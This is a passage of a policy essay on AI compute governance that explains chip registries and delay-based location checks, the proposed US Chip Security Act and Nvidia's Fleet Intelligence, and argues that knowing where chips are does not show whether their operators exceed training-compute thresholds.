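# Knowing where AI chips are and knowing what they compute

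## What a chip registry and a location check establish

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors that companies install in data centres to train and run AI models. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses fixed weights to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. Both consist of arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A law or treaty can set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which it requires developers to report a training run, requires them to obtain a licence for it, or forbids it. A run that the rule forbids is prohibited training.

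The operator runs the chips, and the verifier, perhaps a national regulator or a rival government, checks the operator. Checks usually start from a declaration, the operator's own statement of which chips it has and what they ran. A declared site is a data centre that the operator has told the verifier about, and a hidden site is one that the verifier does not know about. The verifier can use on-site monitoring (inspectors, cameras, seals or meters) at declared sites, but must rely on outside search (satellites, grid records, intelligence or informants) for hidden ones.

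A location check tests whether a chip is at its recorded location, while a workload check tests what a chip, or a cluster of chips wired to work together, has computed. Legislators in Washington have worked on location first because their immediate problem is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Feldgoise, who co-wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is careful about such figures. Indictments and journalism have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, and nobody knows what share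 of the total those represent.

An export-control officer trying to catch a smuggler mostly needs to know which country a chip is in. Enforcing a rule on AI training requires much more information, including what the chips compute.

### From the factory to the rack

A location check needs a record to check against, which a chip registry provides by listing individual chips with their owners and sites. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that an entry might include a unique identifier (such as a serial number), the company that bought the chip, and the place or country where it is in use.

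A chip's registry entry would naturally begin at the factory. Only a handful of companies design and fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so a regulator would need the cooperation of only a few firms to record every new chip they make. The manufacturer would log the serial number and, if the chip has a cryptographic key, its public half. The designer would add the buyer and the intended site when it sells the chip.

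Tracking chips after the first sale is harder, because designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and Feldgoise, in Tavenner's interview, describes each of those transactions as an opening for diversion. To stay current, the registry needs an update for every transfer, with the seller naming the buyer and the buyer confirming receipt and location. It also needs a procedure for chips that break or are scrapped, because otherwise an owner could report a missing chip as broken.

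CSET's report recommends that a single entity know the intended location of each chip and check its actual location, however many times the chip changes hands. The candidates are the chip designers, trusted third parties, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The recommendation makes sense because, if each holder in the resale chain is responsible only for its own customers, one dishonest reseller is enough to make the record unreliable for every chip it handled.

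An inspector checks the registry against the physical chips by visiting a declared site and reading the serial numbers of all the chips there, or of a random sample. A missing chip or an unregistered one is worth investigating. A clean result applies only to the chips inspected and the day of the visit.

Mobile phone networks already run something similar. Every handset has a unique number, and IAPS describes how a network compares it with a central blocklist and refuses to register a phone that its owner has reported stolen. The comparison makes a chip registry look more effective than it is, because a phone needs a network for most of its uses, while an AI chip can train a model inside a building with no outside connection. The registry's operator then learns nothing about the chip until somebody visits.

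### How a delay-based check works

Visits are slow and expensive, which is why most of the interest is in remote methods. IAPS sorts these into three families.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The device works out its own position, as with GPS | 3 to 100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and reception indoors is poor |
| The device reports nearby transmitters or network features | 50 to 500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
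| Servers at known places time the device's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse, and needs a well-placed network of servers |

IAPS favours the least precise of these methods, which it calls delay-based verification and CSET calls ping-based location verification. A regulator is dealing with people who have a strong reason to lie, so a rough answer that is hard to fake is more useful to it than an exact one that someone can forge for $200.

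1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives and tests it against the public key in the registry.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random and new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows which chip's key produced the reply. The time the reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

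Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 200 × *t* kilometres in total, and since it had to go out and come back, the chip can be at most half that far away:

maximum distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

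The round-trip time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. Indirect cable routes, queues at routers, and the time the chip needs to compute the signature all add delay, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. A chip 100 km from the landmark would reply in 1 millisecond over a perfect line, but if the real reply takes 4, the server can establish only that the chip is within 400 km. An operator can add delay on purpose, but that only makes the circle larger. The operator cannot remove delay, which a smuggler would need to do to make a chip in the wrong country look close to a landmark in the right one.

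Locating an arbitrary chip with no prior information is hard, according to IAPS, and its paper leaves several issues open. Showing that a chip is *not* in a restricted country is much easier, and IAPS thinks a feature to do this is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. In its case study of Japan and China, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Tokyo just about rules China out, because the nearest Chinese territory is roughly 1,100 km away. The reply does not show that the chip is in Tokyo, or even in Japan, because part of South Korea is also within range.

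The margin in that example is thin and depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond in air or vacuum, 50% faster than in glass. A verifier who wanted a bound that held for any type of link would use that figure, and a 10-millisecond reply would then allow a distance of 1,500 km, which reaches well into China. The chip would need to reply in about 7 milliseconds to give the same assurance. IAPS warns against shrinking the circle by assuming that traffic moves at speeds typical of the public internet. An operator with a private fibre line avoids the usual congestion and detours and gets faster replies than the averages predict, so these tighter estimates are reliable only against operators who make little effort to evade the check.

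Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, since it must lie where all their circles overlap. Repeated checks also help. If a chip's reply time stays about the same for months and then jumps, somebody may have moved the chip, or a network company may have rerouted a cable. IAPS therefore treats a jump only as a reason to investigate.

### What the check takes for granted

Strictly speaking, the location check locates a private key rather than the chip. The server receives a signature that only that key could have made, and we infer that the chip is wherever the key is. This inference holds as long as the key is still inside its chip and nobody has copied it.

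*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors from RAND, sets out what a chip needs before a verifier can rely on its built-in security. One requirement is a private key that the operator cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence of tampering. If the protection reveals tampering but does not prevent it, someone has to inspect chips at random for that evidence. The paper also gives reasons to expect that skilled attackers could break the security features on current chips. This may not matter much for catching commercial smugglers, since breaking the protections on many thousands of chips would be very expensive. IAPS similarly judges that delay checks combined with a registry would probably make large-scale faking impractical for most actors short of a state, but an agreement between states has to assume that the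 operator is a state.

Hardware fingerprints would tie a signing key more closely to its chip. Tiny variations in transistors and wiring give each chip slightly different electrical behaviour, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function can turn those differences into a response that is very hard to reproduce on another chip. A manufacturer could measure this response at the factory and store a reference in the registry. An inspector could then test whether the chip on a board with a plausible serial number is the one the manufacturer registered. The chip could also derive its signing key from the fingerprint each time it needs one, so it would not have to store a key that could be stolen.

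A fingerprint works only if the chip's response stays stable as the chip heats up and ages. For chips already in the field, somebody would have to take the first measurement on site, with no factory reference to compare it with. A fingerprint also only helps identify the chip, so it makes the claim "this particular chip is within 1,000 km of Tokyo" more believable but doesn't show what the chip is doing.

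### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is the US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced in May 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the bill would require location verification for advanced AI chips, make chipmakers report possible diversion to restricted parties, and have the Commerce Department study further methods.

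The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the central provisions, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism". As far as is practicable with the techniques then available, the mechanism must reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chips to a destination of concern. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and expressly includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based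 location signals, the last of which is the most demanding.

So the act could take full effect without any chip ever responding to a ping, because the Commerce Department would decide whether to require it. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but points out that the "periodic" inspections in the other option are not necessarily unannounced, and an operator who knows the date of an audit can move things beforehand. Nuclear inspectors addressed that problem long ago by visiting at short notice.

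The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment to the House version in June. It opens with an assessment of mechanisms that could reliably verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted or accessed". The words "or accessed" go beyond the March text, which mentions only diversion, but they still concern who gets to use a chip, not what that user computes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Sen. Banks's office, cited multiple unnamed sources as saying that the Senate's package of changes would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two texts in *Important Asia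 Provisions in the House and Senate*. On 18 November Rehman described the chip provisions as still under negotiation, with a final text expected in December. They were not yet law at the start of December.

The semiconductor industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." This account rests on Foster's memory, since Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the story. There is also other evidence that tracking is feasible. IAPS expects that a software-only version would work without new hardware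 on the chip and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia itself now has a product that does something very similar.

A second objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips power. Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In response, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, published by an advocacy group that backs the act, points to a clause that says the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing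 mechanism". The clause answers the kill switch objection but does less to address the worry about vulnerabilities, because a feature that receives challenges and signs replies is still extra code with a network connection, and whether attackers can exploit it depends on how well it is built. The critics' concern about kill switches also has some basis, since IAPS's paper lists disabling or throttling a chip whose location can't be confirmed among the steps regulators might one day take.

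The supporters' claims about privacy are stronger. The landmark server receives a signature and a time, but no part of the model, the training data or the users' requests. In an explainer for the act, CAIS Action Fund presents ping checks as protecting privacy "without enabling government surveillance". IAPS likewise stresses that its mechanisms would not permit invasive monitoring and would let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. This privacy appeals to cloud companies with confidential customers, and it has probably made the bill easier to support. It also means that the location check deliberately leaves out workloads, and a later software update that added them would break the privacy promise its supporters have made.

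### Nvidia's software and CSET's verdict

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool, without waiting for Congress to require one. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool uses server telemetry and communications latency to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, much like the delay-based check. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, and Nvidia will continue to check some customer sites in person after shipment.

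Those 100,000 chips are fewer than a quarter of the number smuggled into China in two years, according to the estimate above. The requirement also applies to companies that Nvidia knows are cloud providers, and a front company set up to buy and resell servers doesn't have to look like one. With Fleet Intelligence, the seller supplies the tool and the customer uses it, and both have a commercial interest in finding no problems. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

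CSET's report is the most thorough public assessment of ways to check where chips are. CSET judged five kinds of method on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and several sorts of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods with the number of diverted chips each would detect. Feldgoise says in Tavenner's interview that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result depends on the range of assumptions simulated, but since it had no exceptions, it at least does not depend on a single value within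 that range.

A location ping can flag a chip, but someone still has to go and find out whether the operator has smuggled it, unplugged it or let it break. CSET proposes a centrally run ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Regulators would let each company choose its own method at first, and BIS could mandate a particular one after a trial period. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists export checks that policymakers could choose from, each selected because it could be in place in about a year.

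CSET makes modest claims for location checks. They would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost the report calls "feasible but non-trivial", which is more guarded than IAPS's figure of $1 million. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. The report also says that the methods have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Good leads would still help BIS because it has so few staff and so little money. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that the bureau currently has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

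### Four claims, and the one that location bears on

CSET evaluated location checks as a tool against smuggling. The framework in Baker and colleagues' paper is a better standard for a rule on training. It covers large-scale AI work, in which thousands of high-end chips run for several months, and it divides compliance into four claims, each of which the verifier must confirm.

1. *Declared uses are truthfully described.* The operator really carried out the training or inference in its declaration, and did not invent a record to cover something else.
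2. *Declared uses obey the rules.* An honest declaration can still describe a violation. One of the paper's examples is an operator that openly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences, and another is an operator that declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices the missing approval.
3. *Declared clusters have no undeclared uses.* The verifier can account for all the large-scale work that the known chips did, including the nights and weekends.
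4. *No clusters are hidden.* The operator has no large undeclared group of chips, whether in a secret building, inside a data centre that the verifier already knows about, or scattered over many places.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale use of AI chips has escaped the rules. The framework is useful mainly because it makes it easy to see which claim a given method supports.

A location check does not help a verifier determine whether an operator's declaration of what its chips computed is true. That requires a workload check, and most proposals for one use the same few pieces, none of which depends on where the original chips were. The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, ordered data and intermediate weights needed to repeat the run. It commits to this record by giving the verifier hashes, short fingerprints of data that fix its content without revealing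 it. The verifier may ask for weight snapshots, which are copies of the model weights in a chip's memory, taken at random moments. It can then use re-execution, repeating part of the declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. This would happen on a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of chips that both sides trust to run the checks correctly and keep secrets from leaking.

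The chip's location is equally irrelevant to whether a truthfully declared run obeys the rules, because that depends on models, data and code. The limitation matters most for undeclared use of declared clusters. A chip that spends a month on a prohibited training run, in the exact rack where the registry lists it, passes every location check during that month. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made a version of this argument in 2025, noting that a chip in a Singapore server could be running regional cloud services for a US company or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. That example holds, but the article goes too far in concluding that tracking at scale is not feasible, since Nvidia now does it for 100,000 chips.

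Location checks do help with the remaining problem, hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues cite inspecting chips, to verify that nobody has sent them to undeclared data centres, as one way to support the claim that there are no such clusters. If every registered chip in a country's declaration replies promptly to a nearby landmark, and the keys are still in their chips, then none of those chips is in a secret facility on another continent.

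The assurance covers only registered chips. It excludes the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have already moved, unless their new owners choose to enrol them. It also excludes chips from manufacturers outside the scheme, such as Huawei, whose AI chips a US export law does not cover. Sites full of such chips have to be found by searches outside the scheme. A location check that places a chip within a radius of 1,000 km, or even 50 km, also cannot separate a declared hall from an undeclared one across the road. A cluster hidden inside or beside a known data centre would therefore pass the check, and only an inspector with a list of serial numbers would notice it.

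Within those limits, a verifier can count the registered chips in a region, which is useful for enforcing a training rule. From that count and the speed of each chip, it can work out the most computation they could perform. IAPS suggests that regulators might treat large concentrations of chips as a hint that training is under way, and even use them to make a rough guess at the size of the model. It mentions the October 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, that comes to about 100,000 chips. But the count measures only capacity, and the same 100,000 chips might be serving a chatbot or training a new model.

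Baker and colleagues point out that an operator that wants to cheat needs to evade only one check and will pick the claim where the verifier is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. This makes the gap more serious than a tally of one claim in four would suggest. Suppose that good location checks and diligent outside search gave a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, while the chance of noticing undeclared training at a declared site was 10 per cent. The operator's risk of being caught would be 10 per cent, and spending more on the search for hidden clusters would not raise it. Better location checks would mainly encourage the operator to keep its chips where it had declared them and run the prohibited training there.

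## What registered chips can do without moving

Take an operator that has registered a data centre with 10,000 H100s, all of which answer every location check promptly. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and 40% of the H100's peak speed is a reasonable assumption for a large run. In one day the site can do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations

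At that rate it passes 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month. The location record is the same at the end of the month as at the start.

A site with 10,000 chips would hold only about one in 2,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI, a research group, has counted worldwide. It would draw roughly 10 megawatts, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts near the lower limit of what satellite images reliably reveal. A verifier would probably know about such a site even if the operator had never declared it.

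### What the proposed thresholds mean for one site

How much a month of undeclared work matters depends on the compute threshold, and the thresholds in published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It sets a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. *Taking control* (2023) had already recommended 10²⁴ as a global cap, around the size of ChatGPT's training run at the time.

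*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10²⁵ as an initial ceiling. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a hard cap at 10²⁷, and so does *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Some thresholds are already law, but they impose duties and don't forbid anything. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵, and California's SB 53, which requires transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶.

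The table uses the same assumptions for each threshold. The last column gives the number of H100s that would reach that threshold by running continuously for a year.

| Operations | Rule | Time for 10,000 H100s | H100s to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 42 minutes | 1 |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: ban on post-training | 7 hours | 8 |
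| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban on training | 3 days | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues: initial ceiling; EU AI Act: safety evaluations | 29 days | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 9½ months | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban | 8 years | 80,000 |

With a cap at 10²⁴ operations, the operator could exceed it in about three days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run that size at around a million dollars. The draft agreement has governments update their chip registers at least every 90 days, and in that time this site could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, around 30 times the 10²⁴ cap. With a cap at 10²⁵, the operator needs a month, so an inspector who comes once a quarter could easily miss the whole run.

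The site would need eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁷, and AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. A registry and a location check are therefore enough to verify compliance with this cap at a single site. A verifier who knows that the building holds 10,000 H100s, and that no chips elsewhere are contributing, can rule out a violation without inspecting any workloads.

That reassurance may not last. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If regulators lowered a 10²⁷ cap at the same pace, it would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years, and the same 10,000 chips could reach it in under eleven months.

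### The argument, premise by premise

The case that location leaves use open rests on four premises.

1. A location check establishes where a chip is and nothing about what it computes.
2. The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work.
3. The rule forbids a kind or an amount of computation, wherever it happens.
4. The registered chips could do the prohibited amount in the time available.

If all four hold, a complete and accurate location record fits an operator that obeys the rule and one that breaks it equally well.

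Location checks leave out workloads by design, so the argument depends on the other premises. The claim that the same chips can do both kinds of work has good support. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring training, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Even a verifier who knows the facility sees no obvious difference from outside. Training and inference are somewhat easier to tell apart, partly because training has usually needed faster links between chips, but a location check doesn't report how a cluster is wired either.

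The premise about the rule is true of every compute threshold in the table. It is false of export controls, which are about places.

The argument can fail on capacity. Under the table's assumptions, an operator with fewer than 80 H100s cannot reach 10²⁴ operations within a year, however it uses them. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning in their draft, which requires registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, because 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ even with faster, lower-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also lists limits on speed, including Miotti and colleagues' proposed ban above 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is also the peak speed of the 10,000-chip site. A verifier can check a speed limit largely by counting chips, provided it knows which of them work together, but checking a limit on total operations requires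 knowing what the chips have done since the last count.

Knowing where chips are leaves open what they compute only at sites above a certain size, which depends on the threshold. Under the strict proposals, that size is tiny compared with a commercial data centre. Scher and colleagues evidently accept this, since their draft has one article for registering chips and another for continuous on-site verification of what the chips do. If the verifier can't get enough assurance about how the chips are used, the draft requires the operator to switch them off.

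### How use changes while the record stays the same

Rental is the simplest case. A cloud company's customers send their work over the internet from anywhere, and the registry does not list them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on selling chips to countries outside their agreement would not, on its own, stop those countries from renting chips inside it. They rely on monitoring chip use to catch prohibited training by renters, and mention a ban on remote access as a further option. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose custody records for whoever holds the chips and identity checks for whoever rents them. US export rules have also begun to cover remote access.

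An operator can also switch some or all of a site's chips from serving customers to training. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips start training while the rest keep running a chatbot, those 1,000 pass 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. Companies have ordinary reasons to shift chips between the two uses, such as a drop in demand, so a verifier that noticed the change would still have to find out what the chips were training.

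A high cap provides less assurance than it seemed to if a developer can divide one run among several registered sites. Developers already train across sites. Google used several data centres for Gemini 1 and 1.5, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a single developer coordinating many locations. Rahman describes a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of fibre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralised, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile".

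Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres of 5,000 each. One site alone would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. All 20 together would need about nine and a half months if the slower links between them caused no delay, and longer in practice. A verifier that assessed each site separately would clear all 20, and all their location records would be accurate. The verifier has to know which sites contributed to the same model and add up their work.

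An operator might also split a run over time, reporting one long run as several short ones, each below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that such splitting may be hard to detect unless the verifier can link computation across clusters and across time. In the *Appendixes* to his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre addresses this with a counting rule. The total for a fine-tuned model includes all the computation used for the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the data. For a model trained on the output of a larger one, the total also includes the larger model's training. Under this rule, reporting the second half of a run as a new run would not lower its total.

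Aguirre's rule works in principle, but to apply it a verifier has to know which weights each run started from, and no chip register records that. The rule also leaves out trial models that people reviewed and discarded. Two sites with the same chips and hours could therefore have very different totals under the rule, if one spent the year on a single model and the other on fifty discarded experiments. Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the regulated quantity, which may be far lower.

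### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, training is one identifiable block of work. But developers now do a growing share of training after the initial stage (pre-training), and it is harder to apply a threshold to this later work.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. *Thomson* (2026) documents a large fine-tuning project that counted 4.6 × 10²³ operations using the EU's hardware-based method. The 10,000-chip site could do that in about 32 hours. Whether it would be legal depends on how it is classified. Scher and colleagues' definitions make it post-training, because it began from an existing model, and it would exceed their post-training limit more than fourfold. If it were classified as a new training run, it would fall below their ban at 10²⁴ and need only approval and monitoring. Under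 Aguirre's rule, the total would also include the computation the original developer used. Someone therefore has to establish the history of the weights before applying any of these thresholds.

Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because much of it is inference. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the cost. If a model has *N* weights, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2*N* operations, and one training pass over that token takes about 6*N*:

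2*N* + 6*N* = 8*N* operations per token

Generation is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic, or more if the developer doesn't train on every attempt it generates. For example, a reinforcement-learning run of 1.2 × 10²³ operations is over the post-training limit if the verifier counts generation, but if it counts only the training passes, the total is 0.9 × 10²³ and the run is permitted. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and they name reinforcement learning as an example, so the natural reading includes generation. The *Thomson* project went further and counted 32 chips that only scored outputs.

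The proportions are quite different when measured in chip time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generation took up most of the chip-hours and energy in reinforcement learning for its reasoning models. This is probably because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, while a training pass processes a whole text at once. A cluster running reinforcement learning may therefore spend most of its time generating text, as a chatbot service does.

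This was a minor issue when reinforcement learning was a small final step. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model. That came to 100,000 chip-hours, or ten hours' work for a site with 10,000 comparable chips. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that reinforcement learning accounted for 17% of the compute in one complete development pipeline, about 1.4 million chip-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial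 models are much larger, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

An agreement might also restrict activities that can't be identified by counting operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how to verify a ban on research into better AI algorithms. It cites a finding that developers had worked out about half the innovations in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. The 10,000-chip site performs that many operations in about four minutes. The paper's candidate measures for declared chips include reviewing training runs for novel methods and monitoring the content of inference for prohibited research. Under such a ban, a verifier could know a chip's location and its exact total of operations and still be unable to tell whether the operator had complied.

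### When location is enough

None of this counts against location checks as a tool against smuggling, where the violation is a chip being in the wrong country, whether or not anyone uses it. Scher and colleagues also argue that, with current technology, inspectors can't verify that chips are not being misused without first knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect known chips to be the easier part of enforcement, since a verifier that knows where a site is but can't establish what it is doing can, as a last resort, have it shut down. They think the search for hidden sites will fail first as thresholds fall. Their argument assumes that governments would close a commercial data centre over an unresolved doubt, and their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles.

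A subtler defence of tracking location is that a chip's country can serve as a proxy for its use. Shavit notes that the US government justified its October 2022 chip controls partly by the concern that China might use the chips to develop weapons against the United States or commit human rights abuses. Those concerns are about use, but American officials had no way to observe what a chip in China was computing, so they restricted the country. This is a sensible shortcut if users in that country are much more likely than others to do the feared work, and if the users are where the chips are. It also takes little effort and avoids inspecting everyone else's workloads.

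Users can rent chips remotely, so a chip's location doesn't show where its user is. Restricting chips by country also blocks harmless work there, and Shavit worries that governments unable to tell harmless work from harmful work will suppress beneficial uses of AI.

For a rule on training, though, the main problem is that knowing which country a chip is in doesn't show whether its owner is breaking the rule. A compute threshold in American law applies to American companies, whose chips are already in approved locations. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would worry most about training in the other's declared data centres, on chips that are in their registered locations. Shavit suggests that if the two governments could agree on permitted uses for export-controlled chips, and could verify that Chinese companies kept to them, it might be possible to reverse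 some of the restrictions.

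## Company records and their inspection

A regulator that wants to know what 50,000 chips did last month can start by asking the company that ran them for its records. Large operators already keep detailed records, which their engineers need for sharing chips between teams, recovering from crashes and billing customers. A workload check based on these records needs no new hardware, so inspectors could begin as soon as a law or an agreement gave them access. But it is the check most vulnerable to a dishonest operator, since the operator writes most of the records.

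### What the records contain

The most useful record usually comes from the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks. For each job, its log gives the user, the number of chips, and the start and end times. Multiplying chips by hours gives chip-hours, so 1,000 chips working for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. With the H100 speed and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier,

1 chip-hour ≈ 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

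| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Who used which chips, and when | What the code did, since users name their own jobs |
| Chip-hour totals | Roughly how much computation a job could have done | How busy the chips really were |
| Saved weights | The size of a model, and how it changed between saves | Any model the operator doesn't hand over |
| Data lists | The kind and amount of data the operator says it used | Whether the run used that data and no other |
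| Cloud bills | The chip-hours a customer paid for | Chips the customer owns, or rents elsewhere |

Cloud bills are harder to falsify than other company records when the cloud provider is independent of the developer, because the provider writes them and loses money on any hour it leaves out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that cloud providers already record hardware configurations, chip-hours, network layouts, power draw and bandwidth for commercial reasons, and rates these records as usable for monitoring today. Their main limitation is that they cover only one provider's customers, and much frontier training happens in data centres that the developer controls.

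The records become more informative when an inspector compares them. Take an operator whose files describe a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the run needed

6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 2.1 million chip-hours. If the scheduler log shows 4 million chip-hours for that job, either the chips ran at about half the expected efficiency or the job included work that the data list omits. The inspector can't tell which from these two records, but now has a specific question to ask.

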